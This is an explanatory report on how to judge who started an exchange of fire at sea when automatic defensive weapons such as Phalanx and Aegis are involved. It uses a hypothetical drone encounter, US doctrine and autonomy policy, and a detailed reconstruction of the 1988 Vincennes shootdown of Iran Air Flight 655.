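# Who Fired First When Automatic Defences Engage at Sea

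## What does it mean to say who started the shooting at sea?

When two states' armed forces exchange fire at sea, each government usually says the other started it. Outsiders have always had trouble checking such claims because there are few witnesses and the two navies hold the best records. Automatic weapons make this harder. Many warships carry guns and missiles that can fire on an approaching object without a new order from the crew, and a drone's software can change its course after its operator loses contact. The first shot may therefore result from a setting chosen hours earlier, a sensor error, or another machine's action.

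The initiation of an exchange of force is the act that starts it, which can mean the first shot, the first hostile act or the first unlawful use of force. A state that fired the first shot may not have committed the first hostile act or the first unlawful use of force.

### Six drones and a destroyer

In a hypothetical case, a destroyer is sailing in international waters off another state's coast when its radar detects six drones 10 km away, closing at 60 metres per second.

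| Time after detection | Distance of the drones | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 km | The ship's radar detects the drones |
| 60 s | 6.4 km | The crew jams the drones' control link, drowning the operators' radio commands in noise |
| 75 s | 5.5 km | Three drones, having lost the link, switch to a preset route that brings them nearer |
| 142 s | 1.5 km | The ship's gun fires in automatic mode |
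| 160 s | 0.4 km, for any still flying | A shore battery launches a missile at the ship |

At 142 seconds, when the drones are about 25 seconds from the ship, nobody aboard gives an order to fire. The crew has already put the gun in automatic mode, in which it fires on any target that meets preset criteria unless a person stops it.

A government could name any of four events as the start: the drones' approach, the jamming, the gunfire or the missile launch. The ship's government will point to the approach, and the coastal state to the gunfire or to the jamming, which was the first thing either side did to the other's equipment. If the drones carried only cameras, the ship's government can point instead to the missile, the first weapon aimed at people.

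If the question is only which shot came first, it was the gun's, provided that the clocks agree and the drones were not themselves weapons. Only 18 seconds separate the gun from the missile, so if the ship's clock and the battery's clock differ by more than that, comparing their records can reverse the order. A one-way attack drone carries an explosive charge and crashes into its target, so launching one at a ship is firing at the ship. If these six drones were of that kind, the first shot came before the radar detected anything.

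*The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, which the U.S. Marine Corps (2022) issues jointly with the Navy and the Coast Guard, describes a warning shot as a signal, not a use of force under international law. On the U.S. view, then, a ship could fire the first round of an encounter without being the first to use force.

According to the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, the handbook is meant for commanders and their staffs at all levels, so an American captain would apply its definitions in an encounter at sea. The handbook defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property it has designated for protection. The definition also includes force that directly hinders the mission or duties of US forces.

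The definition of a hostile act covers only what others do to the United States. If a coastal state defined the term the same way for itself, each government could read its own manual correctly and still conclude that the other committed the first hostile act.

The coastal state might say that act was the jamming, which plainly hindered the drones' mission, but the jamming may not have been force. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook uses the term "cyberspace attack" elsewhere, which implies that an attack can happen without a projectile. However, the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) puts electronic warfare under "information operations", well apart from its rules on force in self-defence. Officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States drafted its model rules for any country to use. Jamming that breaks nothing and injures nobody looks more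 like obstruction than force. The coastal state's argument would be stronger if a drone that had lost its link fell on a fishing boat.

The first unlawful use of force is the hardest to identify, because it depends on law as well as fact. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", a threshold that lawyers dispute. If the drones were attacking, their launch was unlawful and firing the gun was self-defence. If they carried only cameras, but the ship's crew had good reason to believe they were attacking, American doctrine would probably still justify firing the gun. The battery's missile might then be the first unlawful act, though the battery's crew might reply, perhaps just as sincerely, that they were responding to a ship that had just opened fire off their coast.

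### Why a defender may fire first

Many national rules let a warship fire before anyone has fired at it if its commander infers hostile intent from the other side's behaviour. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook defines hostile intent as the imminent threat of the use of force. The rationale is that the UN Charter cannot have been intended to make a threatened state absorb a potentially crippling first strike before it may act. This argument has some weight at sea, where a destroyer that waits for the first hit may be unable to fire back.

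The permitted force must be necessary, meaning nothing else would effectively counter the threat, and proportionate, meaning its nature, intensity, scope and duration do not exceed what a decisive response requires. If time allows, the ship should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw. Within those limits, an American commander has both a right and an obligation to defend the unit.

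Cole and colleagues require both the capability and the intention to attack before a crew can treat a close approach as hostile intent. They also ask whether the crew's belief that an attack was imminent was reasonable given everything known at the time. They give examples of behaviour that may reveal intent, though not a conclusive checklist: aiming weapons, taking up an attack profile, moving close enough to release a weapon, illuminating a ship with radar, and failing to respond to calls and warnings.

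They also list ways a crew can test the other side's intent, including warning shots and illuminating the other party with fire-control radar, the kind that guides weapons. A captain may use the radar to see whether an aircraft turns away, while the aircraft's pilot, trained on the same handbook, reads the beam as a sign that the ship is about to shoot.

In the invented case, too, the ship created some of the evidence it would use to justify its shot. By 142 seconds the drones are close, three have turned nearer, and nobody has responded to the ship's radio calls by steering them away, all of which looks like hostile intent. But the three turned because the ship had jammed their link, and the jamming also left the operators unable to steer any of the six away. This does not make the shot unreasonable, since a drone 25 seconds away is dangerous whatever made it turn, but a fair account of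 who started the exchange would have to include the effects of the jamming.

States turn these permissions into rules of engagement, a military's own orders on when its forces may fire. The official American definition, which the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) reproduces for military lawyers, covers directives on when US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement" with forces they meet, so the orders expressly provide for starting an engagement. Rules of engagement can be stricter than the law because governments add limits for policy reasons. They are also mostly secret. The United States classifies its standing rules, and Cole and colleagues report that almost everyone who reviewed their drafts thought real rules had to be classified. An outsider who hears that a ship "acted within its rules of engagement" usually cannot look up those rules, and complying with them would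 not prove that the shot was lawful.

The rules also differ between countries, even among allies. In some states unit self-defence, a commander's right to defend the ship and other national forces nearby, is also a duty, while in others it is only a right. Some states let higher authority restrict it. Gaston (2017), writing about soldiers on land, found that most European states base self-defence on domestic law and interpret it much more narrowly than the United States does, which can leave their troops unable to respond to an ambiguous threat. One British soldier thought this meant more comrades would be killed. But the broad interpretation can endanger civilians. An investigator quoted by Gaston called the American use of self-defence and hostile intent "one of the main drivers" of civilian casualties in 2011 and 2012. Those casualties happened on land, and the figures may not apply to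 a strait, but the trade-off between protecting forces and protecting civilians does. An American and a European frigate could meet the same six drones at the same distance, and only one of them might have authority to shoot.

### Order, authorship and justification

Arguments about who started the shooting tend to mix three questions, which are what order the events happened in, whose act each event was, and whether it was justified. These questions require different evidence, and answering one does not answer the others.

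Sensors and clocks can establish the order of events. For the drone case, this would in principle take one accurate timeline, with jamming at 60 seconds, the gun at 142 and the missile at 160. But the timeline would not show which events caused which. Eighteen seconds might be enough for a battery already on alert to see the gun fire and respond, but the crew might equally have decided at 100 seconds to launch, in which case the gun fired first but did not provoke the missile.

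Who started the shooting also depends on where the timeline begins. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, recounts events from 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace and Israel shot it down. Israel then bombed the airbase the drone had come from, Syrian missiles brought down one of the Israeli jets, and Israel struck Syrian air defences near Damascus. All sides could agree on these events and still disagree about who started the shooting. Syria could begin with the bombing of the airbase and Israel with the drone, while an Iranian official would probably begin with something earlier.

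Whose act it was is partly a legal question, and two similar terms are easily confused. Attribution of initiation means establishing by evidence which side started an exchange. Attribution of conduct means determining under the law whether an act counts as the act of a state. A warship is part of its state's armed forces, so the burst from its gun is that state's act whether or not a person pressed a trigger. The drones are harder to attribute to a state. Suppose a militia launched them from a fishing boat, and the coastal state's army fired the missile without knowing about the launch. An investigator might prove beyond doubt that the drones began the exchange and still have no grounds for saying that the coastal state began it.

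Whether firing was justified depends on what people knew. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook bases the judgement that a threat was imminent on the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time. A later discovery that the drones carried cameras or explosives therefore does not settle whether the crew was justified. The crew should be judged on what the screens showed and what they had heard. This test fits slightly less well when a gun is in automatic mode, because nobody formed a belief about these particular drones at 142 seconds. The relevant belief is that of whoever switched the mode on and left it on as the drones came in.

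### Why governments fight over the label

A ceasefire is the clearest case. It forbids either side to attack first, but each side normally claims that it may still defend itself, so a government that can blame its opponent for the first shot can fire back and say that it is keeping the truce. During the fighting around the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, AsiaOne's *US strikes Iran in response to attack on cargo ship* (2026) reported that the United States and Iran had accused each other of violating a ceasefire that was about a week old. Being able to blame the other side also gives a government grounds for ending a truce, but it can choose not to use them. Ceder (2026), in *US and Iran exchange fire*, reported that in May the American military called Iranian attacks on three destroyers "unprovoked" and struck back, while President Trump said that the ceasefire then in place was still in effect.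 In July, after Iranian strikes on US military sites in the Gulf, Trump declared the ceasefire "over", according to Scripps News' *Trump says ceasefire ‘over’ as Iran launches Gulf attacks on US bases* (2026).

Claims of self-defence depend more strictly on the label. A state that calls its strike defensive needs to show an earlier or imminent attack. Both sides in the Gulf have presented their strikes as responses to attacks. Press TV's *Iran Navy targets 'command center' aboard US destroyer in retaliation for aggression* (2026) does so in its headline, and Naharnet's *US destroys 5 Iranian crude oil tankers following attacks on US warship* (2026) includes an American statement that does the same. If the first event in such a series turns out to be a gun firing on camera drones, every later strike that relied on it loses some of its justification, though perhaps not all, since a later attack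 can justify its own defensive response.

Allies have to decide whether a treaty obliges them to help. Article 51 allows collective self-defence, in which one state helps to defend another, only if the state being helped has suffered an armed attack. The North Atlantic Treaty likewise commits its members to assist a member that suffers an armed attack. A member whose ship opened fire and was then hit by a missile in reply would first have to explain why the missile counted as an armed attack. Allied governments may also apply different tests, and the U.S. Marine Corps handbook warns that partners in a combined operation can hold different legal positions on self-defence.

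The label affects how much force a country's own public will support. After the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 passengers by the count in The Forge, Washington insisted it was an accident. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. Losing a machine seems to raise less anger. The same article describes war games by the researcher Erik Lin-Greenberg in which players retaliated less aggressively for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft. Losing a drone can still bring retaliation. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in 2019, Trump ordered a strike on Iran but called it off less than an hour beforehand, and the United States turned to cyberattacks instead. In the invented case, the coastal state has lost some drones while the destroyer has a missile coming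 at its crew, so the ship's government would find it easier to rouse its public, even though the ship's gun fired first.

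## How does an automatic defensive system come to fire?

In the invented drone case, the destroyer's equipment had already carried out several steps before the gun fired. Air defence follows much the same sequence whether people or computers do the work: detect an object, form a track, classify it, rank it against other threats, assign a weapon, fire, and assess the result. People can influence every step, the early ones mostly through settings chosen in advance and the later ones by approving or stopping a shot.

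### From radar echo to shot

A radar receives echoes from drones and missiles, but also from waves, rain and birds, so its software filters out anything below a certain strength. Operators can adjust that threshold and choose which sectors to search, but nobody approves individual detections. Setting the threshold high makes a small drone appear late, while setting it low fills the screen with false targets.

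The combat system then joins successive echoes into a track, its running record of one object's position, speed, height and assumed identity. It usually needs several echoes to estimate speed and heading reliably. The system may record two drones flying close together as one track, or swap their tracks as they cross. An operator who notices the error can correct or delete the track.

The system classifies the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. The evidence includes speed, height, radio emissions, known air routes and the response to IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. A missing reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile, since its transponder may be broken or it may be a civilian aircraft without the military codes. In older systems people write the classification rules, and a crew member can change a label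 by hand. Newer software may learn its rules from examples, which makes them harder to inspect afterwards.

The system ranks objects largely by how soon they could reach the ship and how close they would pass. In the drone case, the three drones that turned nearer after the ship jammed them would probably have moved to the top of the list. The crew can reorder the list, but only if someone remembers that the jamming may have caused the turn.

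Before the system assigns weapons, the crew can hold some in reserve or block arcs in which a gun would hit the ship's own masts. The system then matches each target to a missile or gun that can reach it in time. Its mode determines whether it waits for a person to approve the shot or fires unless a person stops it.

After a burst, the radar checks whether the target is still flying. In automatic mode, the system can then fire again at a surviving target without anyone's approval. A crew can order some missiles to self-destruct in flight but cannot stop bullets once they are fired.

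### Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx is a point-defence gun, designed to protect a single ship from incoming threats. Its six-barrelled 20 mm cannon shares a mount with its own search and tracking radars. According to the US Navy, it can carry out the whole sequence by itself, from searching for a target to assessing the kill. It selects targets mostly by their motion, checking whether an object is getting closer, whether its speed lies between a minimum and a maximum, and whether it could still turn to hit the ship. It does not use identification friend or foe (IFF). Once the gun starts firing, its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets and corrects the aim to close the gap between them. The crew can require an operator to fire, or can leave the gun in automatic mode, where they can only stop it.

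Aegis, the larger-scale system aboard the Vincennes, connects a warship's main radar to its missiles and other weapons. Its crew can write rules, known as "doctrine" statements, which the computer applies to every object it tracks. An invented example is a rule to engage any unidentified object within 20 km that is approaching from the north, flying below 100 metres and faster than 250 metres per second. In manual operation, people choose each target and order each shot. In semi-automatic operation, the computer prepares to engage an object that matches a rule, and a person decides whether to fire. In fully automatic operation, the system fires at matching objects unless the crew intervenes.

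An Aegis crew can activate some rules and leave others off, so a ship might respond automatically to fast, low objects from one direction while the crew handles everything else. If a government said that its ship had been "in automatic mode", an investigator would still have to ask which rules were active.

Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile system, has a simpler choice of modes. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT course slides, describes a crew of two. The tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missile. In semi-automatic mode, the computer prompts the crew and waits for a response, which engineers call management by consent. In automatic mode, it engages without crew input and the crew steps in only when something looks wrong, which is called management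 by exception.

Stepping in is difficult for operators. Bertuccelli compares Patriot operators to air traffic controllers and nuclear plant operators, who watch for long periods and must then respond quickly and precisely. The Forge cites research finding that people who monitor a machine are worse at noticing rare errors than people who control it directly, and that they tend to trust it too much. Patriot operators had to catch such errors in 2003, when the system's misclassifications contributed to the loss of allied aircraft.

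Of the three systems, Phalanx leaves the least time for a veto. It can fire 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to recognise a mistake and stop the gun, it will already have fired about 150 rounds.

### How much time the crew has

Navies accept this risk mainly because a missile flying just above the waves stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. For heights in metres, the distance in kilometres at which a radar can first see an object is about

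4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ is the height of the radar and h₂ the height of the object. The distance to the horizon is roughly the square root of twice the Earth's radius times the observer's height. Engineers enlarge the radius by a third in this calculation, because the atmosphere bends radar beams slightly downwards, and that gives the factor of 4.12. A radar at 20 metres can see a missile at 5 metres from 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km.

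The crew's steps also take time. Bertuccelli gives 20 seconds for detecting a launch, 10 to 60 for verifying and identifying the target, and 20 for choosing a launcher and loading data into the missile, a total of 50 to 100 seconds before the crew can fire. Those figures describe a Patriot crew facing ballistic missiles that fly for three to seven minutes. A ship's crew may well be faster, but the figures are still a useful rough guide to how long human checking takes.

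| Incoming object | Time to cover 28 km | Time left after a 50-second decision | Time to cover the last 1.5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone at 60 m/s | 461 s | 411 s | 25 s |
| Missile at 300 m/s | 92 s | 42 s | 5 s |
| Missile at 900 m/s | 31 s | none | under 2 s |

A crew that works quickly can approve a shot at the slower missile and still have time for an interceptor to fly out. The faster missile would arrive 19 seconds before the crew was ready. The last column matters for a gun like Phalanx, whose useful range is roughly 1.5 km. No one can assess a target and give a considered approval in under two seconds, so the crew must either authorise the gun in advance or not use it.

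Raising the radar extends its view only modestly, because the distance to the horizon grows with the square root of the radar's height. Doubling the height to 40 metres extends the view to about 35 km, which adds 25 seconds of warning against the slower missile and 8 against the faster one. A radar aircraft overhead adds much more, but a ship does not always have one.

The case for automatic mode is weaker against drones. The six drones in the invented case were nearly three minutes from the ship when the radar found them, so the crew had time to look at them and decide whether to fire. Their number could still be a problem, because if all six came within range together, the gun would have about four seconds for each.

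In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The attack shows the danger of not delegating the decision to fire, and a captain who remembers it will want the gun switched on.

How confident a crew should be before it allows a shot depends on how many people could die either way. Suppose p is the probability that an object is a real attack, M is the number of people who will die if it is real and nobody fires, and F is the number who will die if it is harmless and somebody fires. If a shot always works and only lives count, firing saves lives on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, that is, when p is greater than F / (F + M).

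Bertuccelli suggests that a missed missile could kill thousands of people on Patriot's side, and a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft fewer than ten. If the numbers are 1,000 and 10, firing makes sense once the probability that the target is a missile reaches about 1%. This may help explain why crews kept the system in automatic mode when they knew its radar could show targets that did not exist, a question he raises. For a ship that stands to lose 37 people, near an air route where a mistake could kill 290, the number aboard the airliner shot down in 1988, the same formula puts the threshold at 89%. The calculation leaves out a great deal, including the loss of the ship and what happens next between the two states. Still, it suggests that settings that are sensible in an empty ocean can be reckless under a busy air route, even with the same gun and crew.

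### Two accidents with Phalanx

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired Silkworm missiles at a group of allied ships that included the American battleship Missouri. The Missouri launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. According to the usual account, the Phalanx on the nearby frigate Jarrett, in automatic mode, misidentified the chaff as a target and fired. Four rounds hit the Missouri, a few kilometres away, without seriously injuring anyone.

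The gun's firing criteria applied to the object it was tracking, so it could hit the Missouri, which was in the line of fire, without misidentifying the battleship. A crew can block fixed arcs of fire to protect its own ship's masts, but these can't reliably protect a neighbouring ship that keeps moving. The false target had also come from a friendly ship's defensive measure. If a neutral state's warship had been where the Missouri was, Jarrett would have fired the first shot at it without anyone aboard Jarrett choosing to.

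On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri's Phalanx gun accidentally shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for the ship. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators found that the officer in charge had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still inside the gun's engagement zone.

A person approved that shot, but the approval covered only when the gun could fire, while the gun's own tracking determined what it fired at. The aircraft and the towed target were close together, and the gun's motion-based criteria did not exclude the aircraft, which had people in it. The exercise was safe only if the officer waited to give approval until the aircraft had left the zone. An investigator who established only that a human had authorised the shot would learn very little about why the aircraft was hit.

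### What American policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under it, a weapon system is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, an operator selects the individual targets or specific group of targets. Patriot in semi-automatic mode seems to be semi-autonomous, while Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous even though someone is watching it.

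The directive has a separate term for that arrangement, an operator-supervised autonomous system, in which people can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt if they are meant to defend a crewed ship or base against time-critical or saturation attacks and they select objects, not people, as targets. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vessels.

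The exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon must still go through realistic testing and a legal review, and its controls must clearly show operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. It must also keep each engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not specify when, so setting the criteria in advance could qualify.

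Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. A Pentagon official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, calls that requirement a myth. The directive's text supports him, since it expressly allows for weapons that need no further input after activation.

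The policy may also have changed since 2023. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the latest update. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that a Pentagon memo on AI from January 2026 had apparently dropped the human-judgment requirement, although the directive still contained it. On 5 June, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

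CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that officials still apply the definition mainly to the drone or munition that delivers the force, and that the new version should also cover the software that chooses targets and directs weapons. That change would bear directly on systems like Aegis. The article is about new AI systems, but Aegis crews have worked with something similar for decades. The ship's computer matches a target to a rule and the missile flies to that target, so examining the missile would not reveal the rule.

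Other states differ on how much human control to require. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a Russian diplomat at a UN debate on AI weapons in May 2023 acknowledged that many delegations put human control first, but said that for Russia "the priorities are somewhat different". If a Russian and an American ship exchanged fire, investigators could not assume that the two navies had left the same decisions to people.

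### When the decision to fire was made

In automatic mode, people make most of the decision before the target appears. Suppose a weapons officer on the destroyer entered the gun's speed limits a week before the drones came, the captain approved automatic mode at noon, and another officer took over the watch at four o'clock, shortly before the radar detected the drones. The watch officer could describe the 142 seconds in detail but be unable to explain why the gun treated a drone at 60 metres per second as a target. The weapons officer could explain that, and the captain could explain why the ship needed automatic mode that afternoon.

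The gun may have been in automatic mode in response to a warning of attack drones in the area, or because the captain had left it that way after an exercise. It would have fired at the same moment in either case, but in the second case the first shot resulted from an oversight.

The faster the target, the less responsibility remains with the person at the console. The watch officer could have done almost nothing about a missile travelling at 900 metres per second, and the people who chose the mode and the criteria had in effect already decided to fire. With the six drones, the officer had more than two minutes to take the gun out of automatic mode, so leaving it there was also a decision.

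## Who fired first in the Vincennes incident, and how is it known?

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it launched two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died. Accounts of that morning often fail to separate the question of who began the fight with the gunboats from the question of why the ship then shot down an airliner. The ship's Aegis system recorded the airliner's whole flight on magnetic tape, so investigators could establish what the aircraft did almost second by second. The evidence for how the gunboat fight began is mostly what people said they saw and heard.

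The main American account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry. At the time of the incident, Iran and Iraq had been at war for nearly eight years, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. After Iraq attacked the Stark in 1987, the United States revised its rules of engagement there. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, wrote in an endorsement attached to the report that commanders did not "have to be shot at before responding". The Vincennes had been in the Gulf for about five weeks and had never been in combat.

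Times here are in UTC, three and a half hours behind Iranian time, and miles are nautical miles of 1.85 km.

### The fight with the gunboats

Early that morning the crew of the American frigate Elmer Montgomery saw seven small boats of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, with men at their machine guns and rocket launchers. The frigate's crew soon counted 13 boats. At about 04:11 they heard the boats' crews questioning merchant ships by radio, and heard five to seven explosions to the north. No merchant ship asked for help. A superior officer sent the Vincennes north to investigate, and the cruiser's helicopter went ahead to watch the boats.

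| Time | Event in the American account | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 06:15 | Boats fire on the helicopter | Its crew saw flashes and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away; people on the Montgomery's bridge heard five detonations |
| After 06:18 | Two groups of boats come within about four miles of the Vincennes | The crew's observations |
| 06:39 | The Vincennes asks permission to fire and reports that the boats are closing | Radio messages to its commanders |
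| 06:43 | Both warships open fire, two minutes after receiving permission | Both governments agree on this |
| During the fight | Boats fire small arms at the warships | Lookouts, and sailors who heard what might have been bullets hitting the bow |

On this account, the Iranians fired the first shot of the day, at the helicopter, and 28 minutes later the Americans fired the first shot between ships. Captain Will Rogers of the Vincennes told Fogarty that the boats had already committed a hostile act by firing on the helicopter. He said he had been ready to break off until they turned back towards his ships.

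The evidence that the boats fired at the helicopter is testimony. A ship's radar does not record muzzle flashes, and Fogarty had no data tapes from any unit except the Vincennes. The detonations lend the testimony some support, but sailors on the Montgomery, eight to ten miles from the helicopter, could not know what the boats were firing at.

Recorded data could have tested the claim that the boats were closing. Aegis had given the groups of boats track numbers, so the tapes should contain their movements. In the published chronology of the air engagement, Fogarty underlined every event that came from the tapes. His account of the surface fight has no such marking and gives no courses or speeds for the boats. The omission matters because the Vincennes was itself heading north at high speed, which could also have reduced the distance. A plot of the ship and the boats would have helped to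 show how much of the closing was due to the boats.

In its *Memorial* (1990), its main written argument to the International Court of Justice, Iran said the boats were on routine coastal patrol that morning when an American helicopter intruded over Iranian internal waters and stayed for up to two hours. According to Iran, the boats warned it off, and the two warships then chased them and opened fire. Iran argued that the boats never came closer than about six kilometres, that the warships reported no damage, and that nobody in a speedboat would choose to attack a guided-missile cruiser. Rogers, however, told Fogarty that fragments or spent bullets had struck his ship's bow.

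The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Iran referred to "a few warning shots allegedly fired" at the helicopter, which is not a denial. The accounts differ mainly on whether the boats were attacking the helicopter or warning it. The current American handbook does not count warning shots as force, so whether the flashes were a hostile act depends on where the gunners were aiming. Iran's list of exhibits includes no statement from the gunners, who would know best.

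Commander David Carlson, captain of the American frigate Sides, leaned towards Iran's reading. In a 1989 article that Iran quoted at length, he wrote that the helicopter was "just too damned close to the boats for its own good". He thought the Vincennes had seen "an opportunity for action" and pressed hard for permission to fire. He had not seen the shots either. His ship was about 18 miles away, so he was probably judging from radio traffic.

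The United States at first said its forces had been outside Iranian territory. The day after the incident, President Reagan told Congress that the helicopter had been on "investigative patrol in international airspace", according to the Reiss Center on Law and Security. The ship's crew had also claimed, in radio warnings to the airliner, that the ship was in international waters. In July 1992 Crowe, by then retired, acknowledged on American television that the Vincennes had been in Iranian territorial waters when it launched the missiles.

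Readers of Fogarty's 1988 report could have worked out that the Vincennes was within the 12-mile territorial sea that Iran claims. Fogarty placed the wreckage about 6.5 miles east of the Iranian island of Hengam, and the missiles hit the aircraft 8 miles almost due north of the ship. The wreckage fell nearly straight down, so the ship was about √(6.5² + 8²), or 10 miles, from the island.

The ship's position makes it harder to say that Iran committed the first unlawful act, though it does not change the order of the shots. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through territorial waters, but foreign aircraft have no such right to fly over them. If the helicopter was over Iranian waters at 06:15, the boats had some reason to warn it off. Crowe's admission concerned the ship at 06:54, not the helicopter 39 minutes earlier. But the helicopter was well north of the Montgomery, towards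 the Iranian coast, which fits Iran's claim.

The most likely reading is that the boats fired somewhere near the helicopter, and that the Vincennes then went after the boats and fired on them first. Whether the boats meant to hit the helicopter is unknown.

### What officials announced and what the tapes recorded

Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas at 06:47, four minutes after the gunfire began, and was in the air for seven minutes. In the first official statements, which Iran collected for the court, Reagan said the ship had fired "to protect itself against possible attack", and Crowe said the aircraft was approaching at high speed.

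| | What officials first announced | What the Aegis tapes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 450 knots | About 385 knots at missile launch |
| Height | Between 9,000 and 7,000 feet just before the launch | 12,950 feet at launch, 13,500 feet when the first missile hit |
| Climb or descent | Diving | Climbing all the way from take-off |
| Transponder code | Mode II, which only military aircraft use | Mode III, code 6760, the airliner's assigned code |

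Crowe also said the aircraft was four or five miles outside the commercial air corridor. The tapes showed it inside the 20-mile-wide corridor, about three miles from the centre line.

The officials' figures came from the Vincennes, whose crew had told their superiors that day that they had shot down an F-14 fighter at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and transmitting a military code. The early announcements largely repeated what the crew believed. John Buche, a State Department official who dealt with the aftermath, recalled in ADST's collection of diplomats' recollections, *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), that the US government was "in full damage-control mode".

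The corrections came slowly. A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July, and analysts at a naval laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, sent preliminary results on 8 July. Yet on 16 July the magazine Flight International, in a passage that Iran quoted, reported that the Pentagon had examined the tapes and still insisted that the airliner had sent the military code. The magazine may have gone to press some days earlier, but its readers that week would have wrongly believed that the tapes supported the Pentagon's claim. The Pentagon released the full findings only after the Secretary of Defense approved them on 19 August.

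There are good reasons to believe the tapes. They contradicted the account given by the navy that held them, so the navy is unlikely to have edited them in its own favour. The analysts rated the data as good as any they had worked with. Sailors on the Sides had also seen the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Iran's evidence agrees with this. Moments before the missiles hit, the pilot told air traffic control that he was climbing through 12,000 feet.

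### Why the crew believed an F-14 was diving at them

The crew had reasons to expect an attack before anyone misread anything. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Crews of American ships in the Gulf were under guidance to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy". The airliner left 27 minutes late, so the printed timetable was little help to the sailor who checked it.

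The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An operator could query an aircraft's transponder through a separate device, which picked up replies from a selected patch of sky. The identification supervisor selected the airliner just after it left Bandar Abbas and kept the device on that setting for almost 90 seconds. An operator had to move the patch by hand, so it did not follow the airliner. Unusual air conditions were carrying radio signals much farther than normal that day, so a military aircraft parked at the airport could have replied with code 1100 in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

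A Vincennes crew member announced over the ship's internal circuit at about 06:50 that the aircraft was an F-14. The combat system never attached the military code behind that identification to the airliner, and a colleague who queried the aircraft's transponder again got only the civilian reply, but the crew continued to call it an F-14. Another officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. On the Sides, two sailors had concluded that it was a civilian flight and said that they had reported this, but the officer they named did not remember hearing it.

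The belief that the aircraft was diving is harder to explain. The height reports that reached Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, then began calling out that it was losing height, even though his own screen would have shown it climbing. Fogarty suggested that he may have read out the distance instead of the height, or confused the two. If he called out "eleven, ten, nine" as the distance in miles fell, listeners could have taken the numbers for thousands of feet. This fits the crew's belief that the aircraft was dropping 1,000 feet for every mile it flew.

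Sailors' memories then added to the confusion. Several remembered a height of about 7,800 feet, and one said he could not get the number out of his mind. The tapes do show that height, but 33 seconds after the first missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

Two military medical specialists advised Fogarty that stress may have made the crew fit new information to what they already expected, a pattern he called "scenario fulfillment". One of the ship's two large guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. The internal circuit was overloaded. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on his air-defence adviser for the rest. The large screens in front of both men showed the aircraft's position and course, but its height appeared only on a smaller display. The adviser trusted the sailors giving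 him reports, and later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

Iran denied that the shootdown was an honest mistake. It argued that the crew must have known the aircraft was climbing, because the ship's own radio warnings gave its height as 7,000 feet and then 10,000 feet. The warnings are strong evidence against the claim that nobody had the right information, but weaker evidence of deliberate fraud, because they came before the worst of the false reports and the sailors reading out the figures were not the people advising the captain.

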